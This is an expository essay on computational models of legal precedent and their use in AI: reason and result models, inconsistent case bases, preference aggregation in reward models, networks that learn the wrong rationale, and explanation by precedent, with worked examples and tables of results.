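In *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning* (2022), Canavotto and Horty propose using the reason model to give machines norms. Thölke explains the problems with two alternatives in *Towards a generalized Reason Model* (2024). Programmers can write norms by hand, which keeps the norms transparent but is impractical for a large and complex set. A system can instead learn norms from data, but then people can't easily see what it has learned. Canavotto and Horty suggest collecting individual decisions and using the reason model to determine what those decisions require in new cases.

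Their two examples are a robot that looks after children and a system that chooses between possible recipients of a donor organ. As Thölke describes the plan, a system would gather cases by observing people or by using machine learning to extract facts from documents. It would then encode the cases in a logical form and check each new situation against them.

A summary of Canavotto's 2023 seminar talk in *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues) describes the resulting norms as "piecemeal, distributed, and responsive to particular circumstances." Jo might settle a question about bedtime on Monday and Jack one about ice cream on Tuesday. Neither parent has to foresee every request or write a general policy. The robot can combine their decisions, and either parent can look up the case behind its answer. The summary still calls the childminder a possible application.

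Other researchers have used parts of the idea. WWTF, a research fund in Vienna, describes a project by Agata Ciabattoni, Horty and Cristinel Mateis that aims to translate large collections of norms, such as traffic regulations, into a form that AI systems can use and explain. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) applies reasons and priorities to agents that learn by trial and error. In its example, someone on a bridge has a reason to rescue a drowning person and a reason not to push anyone off the bridge. Ranking one reason above the other resolves the dilemma without a complete moral theory.

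### Getting the reasons

The proposal requires knowing the reason for each decision as well as the decision itself. A robot that watches Jo give Emma ice cream can record her decision and the factors present, but it can't see which factors Jo considered sufficient. Unless she tells it, the cautious choice is to treat every factor that favored her decision as part of the reason, which leaves it with the result model.

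The difference is easy to calculate for CATO, whose 13 factors on each side allow about 67 million possible conflicts. Take a precedent with three factors on each side. Under the result model it settles every conflict in which the winning side has at least those three factors and the losing side has no others:

2^10 × 2^3 = 8,192 conflicts

If the court named just one of its three factors as sufficient, the precedent settles four times as many:

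2^12 × 2^3 = 32,768 conflicts

Reasons therefore let each decision constrain more later cases, so a mistake also affects more of them. The model treats the reason as outweighing every opposing factor in the case, including any that the decision-maker overlooked. Suppose an annotator approves disclosure because of an emergency and doesn't notice that the patient had explicitly refused. If the refusal is in the list of factors, the system will rank urgency above it, and correcting this later means overruling the decision. Judges choose their reasons knowing that later courts will rely on them. An annotator working through hundreds of examples would need training to do the same, and probably some way to revise a reason after seeing what follows from it.

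Another limitation is that Horty's original model has only two outcomes, which Thölke notes isn't enough for choosing the least bad of several options. The standard model also assumes a consistent case base, but Thölke expects parents from different families to contradict one another.

### When the precedents leave a case open

Even 32,768 conflicts are only about 0.05% of the 67 million combinations. This percentage exaggerates the problem, because most of the combinations involve far more factors than a typical dispute and may never occur. But when a system meets varied situations, its precedents will still often allow either answer.

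Looking for the closest precedent doesn't necessarily help. Prakken proved that if a new case has relevant differences from two precedents with opposite outcomes, neither set of differences contains the other. So checking whether one set contains the other can never show that *Bribed* is closer to *Deceived* than to *NoMeasures*. Deciding which precedent is closer requires something more, such as a ranking of values, numerical weights or somebody's judgment.

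When precedent leaves a case open, a court uses ordinary judgment. Horty pictures judges reasoning naturally about the considerations in front of them, within the limits set by earlier priorities. Open cases are a defect for a program that must always decide, because it cannot use the reason model on its own.

As with HYPO's abstentions, the gaps are more useful if the program can consult someone. The reason model also shows that the manager's request is open because no decision has compared urgency with the danger to the man's job. A person can then supply a verdict and a reason, which will also cover similar requests. If the answer contradicts an earlier priority, the program can ask whether the person means to overrule it.

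However, any new opposing factor, however trivial, leaves a case open. If the list includes "the recipient is known to gossip," the nurse's system would have to ask about a talkative co-worker while the man lies unconscious. A childminder can phone a parent about ice cream, but can't wait for an answer when a child is choking. Developers could reduce such delays by finding common combinations of factors that are still open and asking people about them before deployment.

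Consulting people about open cases won't reveal a factor that is missing from the list. If nobody had thought to include δ2, the manager's request would look exactly like the co-worker's, so the system would treat disclosure as forced and give the manager the diagnosis without asking anyone.

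## Conflicting precedents

The reason model requires each new decision to keep the case base consistent, which assumes that it was already consistent. Real case bases often aren't, because judges overlook earlier decisions or disagree with them. Once two precedents contradict each other, adding another case cannot remove the contradiction. A court then cannot decide any case without breaking the original rule, even a case unrelated to the contradiction.

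### Adding no new contradictions

Horty sketched a way to adapt his rule of precedent to inconsistent case bases, and *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* (Canavotto, 2022) develops it. A contradiction is a pair of opposing reasons that courts have ranked both ways in past cases. Canavotto's rule lets a court make any decision that adds no contradictions to those already in the case base. If the case base has none to start with, her rule permits exactly the same decisions as Horty's.

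Her example has two conflicting precedents and a third case that contains all their factors. The factors are abstract, but they fit the nurse's cases. As before, π1 is urgency, π2 is the recipient's medical role, δ1 is the lack of consent, and δ2 is the danger that the recipient could use the information against the patient.

In the paramedic's case, {π1, π2, δ1}, the court allowed disclosure because of urgency, so {π1} outranks {δ1}. Suppose a second court hears the manager's request, {π1, δ1, δ2}, and rules against disclosure for lack of consent alone, so {δ1} also outranks {π1}. A third request comes from a company doctor who treats emergencies but also advises managers on whom to dismiss, so all four factors are present.

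| Decision | Reason | New contradiction | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose | {π1} | The manager's case ranked {δ1, δ2} above {π1} | No |
| Disclose | {π1, π2} | None | Yes |
| Withhold | {δ1} | The paramedic's case ranked {π1, π2} above {δ1} | No |
| Withhold | {δ1, δ2} | None | Yes |

If the court withholds the diagnosis for lack of consent alone, it ranks {δ1} above all the opposing factors, including {π1, π2}. The paramedic's case ranked {π1, π2} above {δ1}, and the manager's case didn't involve medical staff, so this contradiction would be new. The court can still decide for either side, but not on urgency alone or lack of consent alone.

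The original contradiction has limited effects. If another paramedic asks in an emergency, the court must still allow disclosure, because withholding would again rank {δ1} above {π1, π2}. But the first precedent no longer protects the co-worker giving first aid, whose case involves only urgency and lack of consent, so the court may now decide his case either way.

Canavotto proves that a court always has at least one permitted decision. If a court cannot allow disclosure even when its reason includes every factor for disclosure, an earlier court must have ruled for withholding, for a reason that is also present in the new case. The earlier case must also have had at least the same factors for disclosure. The new court can then withhold and cite every factor for withholding, because this only repeats priorities that the earlier court set and so adds no contradiction.

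Contradictory duties are therefore impossible too. A court has a duty to decide for a side only when all its permitted decisions favor that side, so it could have a duty to decide for both sides only if it had no permitted decision.

Sometimes the rule permits both outcomes even though each contradicts some precedent. Canavotto suggests preferring a decision that conflicts with fewer precedents and has at least as many in its favor. She leaves open how to choose an outcome when each side has some possible decisions that are better than some of the other side's. Counting precedents also gives a careless decision as much weight as a landmark one.

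Canavotto shows that a program can check the rule by examining at most two pairs of opposing reasons per precedent. For CATO's case base, that is fewer than 300 of the 67 million possible pairs.

### Rank, time and overruling

Courts can also settle conflicts by asking who made each decision and when. The usual principle in common-law systems is to follow the most recent decision of the highest court.

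Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024), in *When Precedents Clash*, formalize this by recording a court and a date for each case along with its facts and outcome. Their model also records which courts rank above others and whose decisions bind whom. In England, for example, the High Court must follow the Court of Appeal but not a County Court. The model handles a new case roughly as follows:

1. Collect the relevant earlier cases from courts whose decisions bind this one. The a fortiori test of the result model is one way to define relevance.
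2. Remove any case that a court with the power to do so has overruled.
3. Remove any case that this same court decided *per incuriam*, meaning in ignorance of a binding precedent.
4. Among the cases that remain, follow the latest one from the highest court.

The same researchers' *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* applies a similar procedure to a High Court case with six relevant precedents, listed here from oldest to newest.

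| Precedent | Winner | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| First | Plaintiff | The Supreme Court overruled it in the third |
| Second | Plaintiff | Still binding, but from a lower court than the third |
| Third | Defendant | Binding, from the Supreme Court |
| Fourth | Plaintiff | Per incuriam, because it went against the third |
| Fifth | Defendant | Not binding, from a County Court |
| Sixth | Plaintiff | Not binding, from a County Court |

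Four of the six precedents favor the plaintiff, but the High Court must find for the defendant.

The third step can be complicated. A court that went against a precedent did nothing wrong if another court had already overruled that precedent. But the overruling decision may itself have been per incuriam, in which case the precedent was still good law. The program has to follow such chains back until they end. A lower court also can't ignore a higher court's decision just because it was per incuriam, as English judges affirmed in *Cassell v Broome*.

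Di Florio and colleagues prove that the principle gives a single answer if at least one binding precedent remains and no two remaining binding precedents from the highest court are simultaneous. They treat decisions from the same day or week as simultaneous because the second court could hardly have read the first court's reasons. If two such decisions conflict, the model returns both outcomes.

Courts of equal rank can also disagree, as in India, where two benches of the same size sometimes reach opposite conclusions about the same law. *Falkor-IRAC* (2026) describes a legal research system that flags such a conflict as unresolved and lowers its stated confidence.

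Preference labels usually have dates but no ranks. A developer could add ranks, for example by letting a review panel's decisions override those of individual annotators, and could also let newer guidelines override older ones. These rules would settle many conflicts and leave a record of how each was settled. The panel could still be wrong, as a supreme court can.

### Learning how far to trust each precedent

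When a dataset has no ranks or dates, the only evidence about a precedent's authority is how well it agrees with other cases. *The Result Model under Inconsistent Knowledge* (Morello, Ciabattoni and Gray, 2025) tested this idea on 201 US court opinions about traffic stops. Each court had to decide whether the police had enough reason to suspect drugs to justify detaining a driver for longer, and the courts found that they did in about 62% of the cases.

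Annotators described each case using 18 possible factors, all of which favor the police, such as nervous behavior or a refusal to consent to a search. If a court found suspicion, the precedent therefore applies to any new case with at least the same factors, and if it found no suspicion, the precedent applies to any new case with no additional factors. The precedents often conflict. Some courts found suspicion when the only factor was that the vehicle's contents suggested drugs, while others found no suspicion despite that factor and several more.

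The researchers compared four ways of predicting a new case:

- *Strict Binary* gives an answer only if all the applicable precedents agree.
- *Binary Majority* counts the precedents on each side and abstains if there is a tie.
- *Bayesian Individual Majority* also takes a vote, but a less reliable precedent is less likely to cast one. The program repeats the vote many times with random draws.
- *LOPA*, the Log-Odds Precedent Aggregator, adds up the strength of the evidence from each precedent.

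The last two learn reliability in the same way. For each precedent, the program finds the training cases to which it applies and counts how often the court reached the same outcome (r) and how often it reached the opposite one (s). The estimated reliability is roughly r/(r + s). The program represents reliability as a probability distribution to capture uncertainty. Eight agreements out of ten and 80 out of 100 both suggest 80%, but the distribution is narrower in the second case.

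LOPA converts each precedent's reliability θ into log-odds, log(θ/(1 − θ)), and adds these up for each side. A precedent with 50% reliability contributes nothing, one with 60% contributes 0.41, and one with 90% contributes 2.20. If two precedents at 60% oppose one at 90%, a vote weighted by reliability favors the pair by 1.2 to 0.9, while LOPA favors the single precedent by 2.20 to 0.81. LOPA also corrects for how often each side wins overall and drops redundant precedents to avoid counting similar evidence twice.

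In one of the test cases, Binary Majority and LOPA made different predictions. The driver was nervous, refused consent and gave suspicious answers, and there was a fourth factor labeled "other." Two precedents pointed to suspicion, one with the first three factors and the other with only nervousness and suspicious answers. The single precedent against suspicion had all four. Binary Majority predicted suspicion, two to one. LOPA dropped the precedent with two factors because the one with three already covered it. It then gave more weight to the precedent against suspicion, which had the better record, and correctly predicted that the court would find no suspicion.

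For the main comparison, the researchers split the cases at random 30 times, each time training on 80% and testing on the rest. They also included a random forest, a standard learning algorithm that combines many decision trees. The scores are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each outcome, F1 combines the share of predictions of that outcome that were right with the share of its actual instances that the model found. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the two outcomes, so a model can't do well just by predicting the more common one.

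| Model | Cases answered | Macro-F1 when it answered | Macro-F1, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict Binary | 69% | 0.841 | 0.733 |
| Binary Majority | 83% | 0.786 | 0.751 |
| Bayesian Individual Majority | 86% | 0.780 | 0.750 |
| LOPA | 86% | 0.783 | 0.754 |
| Random forest | 100% | 0.740 | 0.740 |

The last column replaces every abstention with a prediction of suspicion, the more common outcome. LOPA does best, but only by 0.014 over the random forest and 0.003 over simple counting. With about 40 cases in each test set, I don't expect such small gaps to be stable.

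Learning reliability seems to have added little to accuracy here, but LOPA's explanations are shorter, with an average of 2.5 precedents per decision compared with 6.1 for Bayesian Individual Majority.

The confidence scores may be more useful. With a higher confidence threshold, LOPA answered fewer cases but generally did better on them. At the threshold where it answered about as many cases as Strict Binary, it still answered some cases where the precedents conflicted and abstained on many where they all agreed, which can happen when all the precedents are weak.

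Every factor in the data favors the police, so the experiment provides little evidence about how to weigh opposing considerations, which is the hard part of the nurse's cases. The data also have no dates, so a precedent's reliability score can depend on decisions made after the case it helps to predict. Reliability here means agreement with other courts, so a judge who was right when most others were wrong would get a low score.

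### One reward function for many annotators

A reward model has to combine conflicting judgments too, but its developers rarely choose the method explicitly. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which method standard training amounts to. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects annotators' choices but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is. They proved that when there is hidden context, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their *Borda count*:

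Borda(A) = the average, over the other answers B, of P(A preferred to B)

The name comes from a voting rule that scores candidates by their average position in voters' rankings. The proof assumes unlimited data, evenly sampled pairs and a model that can give each answer any score.

Suppose the manager asks an AI system for the unconscious employee's diagnosis, and annotators compare three answers. The first refuses, the second explains what first aid the man needs without naming the diagnosis, and the third names it. Sixty percent of the annotators rank the refusal first, then the first-aid answer, then naming the diagnosis. The other 40% rank the first-aid answer first, then naming the diagnosis, then the refusal.

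| Answer | Against refusing | Against first aid | Against naming | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Explain first aid | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Name the diagnosis | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The first-aid answer gets the highest reward, although a majority prefers a refusal over either alternative. That seems a sensible compromise. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that Borda count favors broadly acceptable answers over those with narrower but stronger support. Critics object that the rule can reward blandness.

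Choices that look technical can change the outcome. Many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training, treating the minority as noise. Halpern and colleagues point out that this turns Borda count into the *Copeland rule*, which ranks answers by how many pairwise contests they win. Refusing wins both of its contests, so it now comes first.

Near-duplicates also affect Borda counts. If the dataset contains three more wordings of the refusal, and annotators are indifferent between the wordings, each refusal has a Borda count of 54% and the first-aid answer drops to 52%, even though nobody's opinion has changed. LOPA guards against a similar problem by removing redundant precedents.

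Annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who want a refusal falsely rank the first-aid answer last, its Borda count falls to 40% and the refusal wins.

*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) proposes training losses that correspond to other voting rules, so that developers can choose a rule deliberately. But no choice of loss can recover how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. In their example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. If 80% of users lose one point of benefit from seeing the information and 20% gain ten, showing it raises the average benefit by 1.2 points, but 80% of the comparisons go against showing it.

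They also proposed detecting the problem by training a reward model that outputs a distribution of scores for each answer. They tried it on Anthropic's preference data, where some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. One version of the model attributed 11% of the variation in scores to hidden context in the helpfulness data and 23% in the harmlessness data, but 47% when they combined the two. The model had no information about which instructions each annotator had followed. Like LOPA's confidence scores, a wide distribution can show that there is a dispute, but a person still has to find out what it is about.

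### Error, missing features and values

*A Bayesian View of the Result Model* (Morello and Ciabattoni, 2025) traces inconsistent precedents to badly designed factors, differences in judges' values, and borderline cases that the same judge might decide differently on another day. A learned reliability score or a pooled reward doesn't distinguish these causes, although they call for different responses.

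Pooling works best for random error. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer, standard training ranks the answers by their average benefit. But some labels may not express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no real opinion about, and gave different answers months later. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. The new verdicts aren't necessarily better, since people may also be inconsistent because they find a question close. Asking the same annotator the same question twice is a cheap test of consistency, but few preference datasets allow it.

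Conflicts caused by missing features need a different fix. In the traffic stops, "vehicle contents suggest drugs" covered both a strong smell of marijuana and the presence of syringes. Courts tended to find suspicion in the marijuana cases but not in the syringe cases, so splitting the factor in two would probably remove much of the apparent conflict. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a similar problem with instructions, where one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Asking each annotator the same question twice won't reveal the difference, because each answers consistently.

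If people agree on the facts, understand the question in the same way and still give opposite answers when asked again, they probably disagree about values. But they may not object to each other's answers, because a prompt can have several acceptable ones. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) says work on pooling preferences has neglected this possibility. Where people do object, more data won't help. Somebody has to decide whose view prevails, or whether the system should answer different users differently.

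The second judge may have ruled against the manager because she didn't know about the paramedic's case, thought this emergency was less serious, or cares more about consent. Her stated reason, lack of consent, makes the last explanation more likely but doesn't rule out the others. The quickest way to find out would be to ask her, and developers can often still ask their annotators.

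## Classifiers that are right for the wrong reasons

A system can agree with nearly every decided case and still miss part of the *rationale*, the conditions that determined the outcomes. With real cases it is hard to tell whether a system has learned the rationale, because people may disagree about what it was. To avoid this problem, Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, invented a welfare benefit, wrote down its conditions and trained neural networks on decisions that followed them exactly.

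### A benefit with six conditions

The benefit helps pensioners pay for visits to a spouse in hospital. A claimant qualifies only if all six conditions hold:

1. The claimant has reached pensionable age, which is 60 for women and 65 for men.
2. The claimant paid contributions in at least four of the last five years.
3. The claimant is the patient's spouse.
4. The claimant is not absent from the UK.
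5. The claimant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. The claimant lives within 50 miles of the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, or farther away if the patient is an out-patient.

A program generated 2,400 training cases, half of them eligible. For each of the 1,200 ineligible cases, it chose one condition to fail, using each condition 200 times, and filled in the other features at random. Each case had 12 relevant features and 52 irrelevant ones. Bench-Capon trained networks with one, two and three hidden layers, and tested them on 2,000 new cases of the same kind. The networks classified 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% of these cases correctly, respectively.

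He then tested what the networks had learned about the age condition, using cases that met every other condition and varied only in the claimant's age and sex. The networks with one and two hidden layers approved claimants of any age, even small children. The network with three hidden layers responded to age and sex, but its thresholds were much too low, and those for men and women were 15 years apart instead of five. It was also the least accurate of the three. None of the networks had learned the distance condition. They approved claimants at any distance, whether the patient was an in-patient or an out-patient.

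### How the networks got away with it

Most ineligible claimants in the data failed several conditions at once, so a network could usually reject them without noticing all the failures. Bench-Capon estimated the effect. Suppose a network knows four of the conditions and assumes that the age and distance conditions always hold. It correctly rejects the 800 cases that fail one of the four known conditions by design. In the other 400 cases, the designed failure concerns age or distance, but the remaining features are random. If each known condition fails half the time by chance, the number of ineligible claimants who pass all four is

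400 × (1/2)^4 = 25

So the network makes 25 mistakes in 2,400 cases, an accuracy of about 99%. By the same reasoning, a network that had learned three conditions would make 75 mistakes, and one that had learned only two would make 200 and still be right 92% of the time.

To check this explanation, Bench-Capon generated new test cases in which every ineligible claimant failed exactly one condition. Accuracy fell to between 72% and 77%. A network that had learned four conditions exactly would have scored about 83%, so these networks had probably learned some of those four imprecisely.

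He then trained new networks on single-failure cases. The network with one hidden layer scored 98% on the single-failure test, up from 72%. It still approved people 15 years too early, but it got the five-year difference between men and women right and now treated in-patients and out-patients differently. On the original test it scored 99.25%, the same as before, so that test could not distinguish a network with a fairly good rationale from one that would pay a pension benefit to a child.

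Bench-Capon could generate the right training cases because he had written the conditions. He suggests that real claims might resemble the cases that fail only one condition, since people with no chance of qualifying rarely apply, but he doesn't consider this argument conclusive. Preference data probably include some rejected answers with one fault and others with several. If annotators reject an answer that is rude, false and too long, a reward model can correctly rank it below the preferred answer by penalizing any one of the three faults. A pair of answers that differ only in accuracy would show whether the model has learned to penalize falsehood.

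### Testing one condition at a time

*Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) repeated the experiment with newer software and up to 50,000 training cases. It also added two test sets that each isolate one condition. In the age test, every claimant meets the other five conditions while age and sex vary over their full range, so a network can do well only if it has learned the age condition. The distance test does the same for distance and patient type. The table gives average accuracies over 50 runs for networks with one hidden layer. "Mixed-failure" cases are Bench-Capon's original kind, in which an ineligible claimant may fail several conditions.

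| Training cases | Mixed-failure test | Single-failure test | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 mixed-failure | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 50,000 mixed-failure | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 2,400 single-failure | 96.1% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 single-failure | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

Half the claimants in the distance test are eligible, so a network that approved everyone would score 50%. A network that rejected everyone in the age test would score 57.5%, so 60.2% is a poor result.

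The kind of training data mattered more than the amount. Increasing the training set from 2,400 to 50,000 mixed-failure cases raised the score on the distance test from 50% to 64%. Switching to single-failure cases raised it to 86% without adding any cases. But at both sizes, the networks trained on mixed-failure cases did better on the mixed-failure test. A developer who chose networks by accuracy on that test would pick the ones with the worse rationale.

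The mixed-failure test is even less sensitive here than Bench-Capon's estimate suggests. With the ranges Steging and colleagues used, a random claimant has a 19% chance of having paid enough contributions and a 30% chance of having capital low enough to qualify. About 1.4% meet both conditions and are also spouses present in the UK. A network that applied those four conditions but not the ones on age and distance would therefore make about six mistakes in 2,400 cases. Its accuracy would be 99.8%, the same as that of the network trained on 50,000 mixed-failure cases.

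Networks could learn the two missing conditions in a simplified version of the task that had only those conditions, age and distance, and no irrelevant features. They scored about 98% or better on both isolating tests, even after training on mixed-failure cases. With only two conditions, an ineligible claimant has at most one other failure that could hide the relevant one.

Steging and colleagues also tested networks on a real area of law, the Dutch rules on when someone must pay for damage they caused. They described cases by ten yes-or-no features, which allows 1,024 possible cases. One condition for having to pay is that the wrongful act is attributable to the person. Networks trained on 500 cases scored 98% to 99% on an ordinary test and 91% to 94% on a test that isolated this condition. The second result is weaker than it looks, because the act is attributable in 87.5% of the cases in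 that test, so a network could score 87.5% while ignoring the condition. For the network with three hidden layers, an accuracy of 91% implies that it wrongly predicted a duty to pay in about two-thirds of the cases where the act was not attributable. Steging and colleagues put this share at 87.5%, based on the network's average output.

They recommend such tests as a general method and compare them to unit testing, in which programmers check each component of a program separately. But somebody has to think of a condition before testing it, as with HYPO's hypotheticals.

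### What SHAP and LIME missed

An explanation tool might reveal a missing condition that nobody had thought to test. In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij applied two popular tools, LIME and SHAP, to the welfare networks. LIME makes many small changes to a case, records how the network's output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. SHAP divides the credit for an output among the features, using a game-theory method for splitting a payoff among team members. Both tools score each feature by how far it moved the output toward one verdict or the other.

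SHAP scores showed the problem in the network trained on 2,400 mixed-failure cases. Sex and patient type were not among the 20 highest-scoring features, and distance scored about as low as the irrelevant features.

The network trained on 50,000 mixed-failure cases scored only 64% on the distance test. It used both patient type and distance but combined them incorrectly. SHAP now gave both features high scores, so a reader would probably conclude that the network had learned the distance condition, but a list of important features doesn't show how a network combines them. LIME's results agreed with SHAP's.

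A feature's low score can also mislead. Sex changes the verdict only for people aged 60 to 64, so even a perfect network would give it little weight on average. Bench-Capon found a related problem in 1993, when he trained a network in reverse to produce typical features from a verdict. Distance and patient type hardly stood out, because an eligible claimant can have any value of either, as long as the combination of the two is right.

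### Attaching reasons to a few cases

Another way to improve the rationale is to have an expert supply parts of it during training. In *Argument Based Machine Learning Applied to Law*, Možina, Žabkar and colleagues (2006) modified an algorithm that learns if-then rules to use reasons attached to individual cases. If a case comes with a reason, at least one rule that accounts for the case must include that reason among its conditions.

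Their introductory example is a bank that decides whether to give customers credit. It approves Mrs. Brown, who is rich but doesn't pay regularly, and Miss White, who pays regularly but isn't rich. It rejects Mr. Grey, who is neither rich nor a regular payer. Both women are blond and Mr. Grey isn't, so "approve blond customers" fits all three decisions. If an expert adds that Mrs. Brown got credit because she is rich, the hair rule can no longer account for her case, and the program has to find a rule that mentions wealth. The reason narrows the choice but doesn't leave only one rule, since "approve customers who are rich and blond" would still be acceptable.

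The researchers tested the method on 2,400 mixed-failure welfare cases, using 70% for training. Given no reasons, the program learned six rules and classified 99% of the test cases correctly. Five of the rules were right or nearly right, but the sixth rejected everyone over 89, and no rule used distance.

The program chose which cases needed reasons by repeatedly training on part of the training data and testing the resulting rules on the rest. An expert explained the verdict in the case it got wrong most often, and the program learned a new set of rules. One explanation was that an in-patient's spouse lived too far from the hospital. After that, a rule about in-patients and distance replaced the rule about people over 89.

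With reasons for seven cases, the program had rules for both in-patients and out-patients, although it put the threshold at 735 and the correct figure in this version of the data was 750. It had five rules about contributions, but a complete account would need ten. It misclassified only one of the 720 test cases. The increase in accuracy from 99% to 99.8% understates how much the rules had improved.

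The program never learned that men qualify later than women. Every ineligible man between 60 and 65 in the data also failed some other condition, so leaving out sex caused no mistakes and the expert had no reason to mention it. Asking only about mistakes saves the expert a lot of work, but, like measuring accuracy, it misses wrong reasoning that still produces right answers.

The expert's reasons were probably also better than you could expect in practice. The researchers who ran the program didn't know the conditions, but their coauthor Bench-Capon had written them, and he presumably supplied the reasons. In a further test, Možina and colleagues replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones, which made about one label in ten wrong. Accuracy was then 92.0% with the reasons and 88.7% without them. But the reasons contained no errors, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when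 the expert is wrong too.

Routine legal decisions often come with a short justification, which could supply the reasons. Most preference data don't include reasons, so a developer would have to ask annotators for them. This is much more practical if the approach needs reasons for seven cases rather than 2,400, at least for a problem this simple.

### Training cases as precedents

Sometimes nobody outside the company that owns a classifier can retrain it or see how it works. Prakken and Ratsma (2022), in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, propose explaining such a classifier's outputs by citing its training cases as precedents. Their method requires the training data, the output to be explained, and which way each feature counts.

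*A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about predicting whether offenders will commit another crime. The training data include a 30-year-old with five previous offenses, labeled "high risk." If being younger and having more offenses both count toward high risk, this case supports the same label a fortiori for a 24-year-old with ten offenses. This reasoning follows the result model of precedent, which suits training examples because they come without reasons.

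If no training case is strong enough, the explanation becomes a dispute like those in HYPO and CATO. It starts from a training case with the same outcome and the fewest relevant differences. Suppose the classifier labels a 35-year-old with nine offenses high risk, and the precedent is a 30-year-old with five. Relying on that case means assuming that four more offenses make up for being five years older. A user can accept or reject that assumption. If the precedents support the opposite label, the explanation shows that the output contradicts them.

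Prakken and Ratsma tested the method on three public datasets. The Mushroom data label samples as edible or poisonous, the Churn data record whether customers canceled a telecom service, and the Admission data concern applicants to master's programs. The researchers set the direction of each feature automatically, from its correlation with the outcome. They counted a case as inconsistent if another case was at least as strong for its outcome but had the opposite outcome.

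| Dataset | Cases | Features | Consistent, all cases | Consistent, 500 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 8,124 | 22 | 98.8% | 98.6% |
| Churn | 7,032 | 21 | 48.4% | 84.2% |
| Admission | 500 | 7 | 79.8% | 79.8% |

With 500 cases each, Churn is slightly more consistent than Admission. The full Churn dataset looks the least consistent, but it is 14 times as large as Admission, and every additional case is another chance for a conflict. A few exceptional cases cause many of the conflicts. Removing 11% of the Churn cases, or 3% of the Admission cases, makes the rest consistent.

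For cases described by factors, Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, proved that a case base is consistent exactly when some classifier can reproduce all its decisions while always respecting the a fortiori principle. The Churn data is inconsistent, so a classifier that fitted every label would have to violate the principle. The best classifier Prakken and Ratsma tried had an F1 score of 0.72 on the inconsistent Churn cases and 0.89 on the consistent ones, so it would be useful to warn users when a case is inconsistent.

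Van Woerkom and colleagues extended the analysis to data from COMPAS, a program used across the United States to assess the risk that offenders will reoffend. They found that a relatively small number of *landmark* cases, which set a new precedent relative to the other cases, determine the outcomes of almost all the rest. If this holds for other datasets, people could review the landmarks instead of the whole case base.

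### When a precedent is too easy to find

A large case base contains a precedent for almost any case. When all the data was used, more than 90% of the cases in each of the three datasets had a precedent with no relevant differences. Cases also had many equally good precedents, an average of 77 for Churn and 106 for Admission, so the choice of which one to show a user is largely arbitrary.

This matters more because wrong predictions often have precedents too. In the Admission data, 95% of the classifier's correct predictions had a precedent with no relevant differences, compared with 69% of its incorrect ones. In the full Churn data, the figures were 97% and 94%, so a telecom customer who received a wrong prediction would nearly always get an apparently solid precedent for it.

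The method also assumes that each feature counts in the same direction in every case, and the distance condition in the welfare benefit violates this assumption. If greater distance always counts in favor of a claim, an eligible claimant who lives 30 miles from an in-patient is a precedent for approving one who lives 70 miles away, which is wrong. If greater distance always counts against a claim, an eligible claimant who lives 60 miles from an out-patient is a precedent for approving one who lives 20 miles away, which is also wrong. Prakken and Ratsma acknowledge that their method may be less suitable for classifiers that combine features in such ways.

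### Justifying an output without explaining it

A precedent may give a good reason for a classifier's output even though the classifier didn't use that reason. Suppose every claim concerns an in-patient, so living closer to the hospital always helps, and the network has learned nothing about distance. It correctly approves a claimant who lives 20 miles away. The method can cite an eligible claimant who lived 30 miles away as a precedent, and a reader will naturally think that distance played a part in the approval. But the network would have approved the first claimant even at 90 miles.

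If the claimant did live 90 miles away, the method would do better. Every correctly approved claimant in the data lived within 50 miles, so the explanation would have to include the assumption that something else made up for the extra distance. The method can therefore expose a bad output, but not a bad rationale behind a good one. The welfare networks had bad rationales even though about 99% of their outputs on the ordinary test were right.

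Prakken and Ratsma concede that their explanation "can fully deviate from the way the prediction model works", and describe it as a justification of the output in terms of another model. They also discuss a criticism by Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who argues that high-stakes decisions call for models people can interpret directly. She worries that a separate explanation model must predict less well than the classifier, since otherwise it could replace the classifier, and may therefore lead users to reject correct predictions.

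They reply that the method takes the classifier's output as given, rather than making rival predictions, and shows what one must assume to defend it. This helps users criticize the output as well as understand it. They think the only way to find out whether this works better than interpretable models is to develop and test both.

This seems a fair answer to Rudin's worry about rival predictions, but the researchers have not yet tested their explanations on users. The reply also does not answer the first objection. Someone appealing a single decision may be satisfied to learn whether the precedents support it, but a developer also needs to know what the system will do in cases nobody has checked. Tests that isolate one condition at a time are better evidence of that.

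## Casuistry in bioethics

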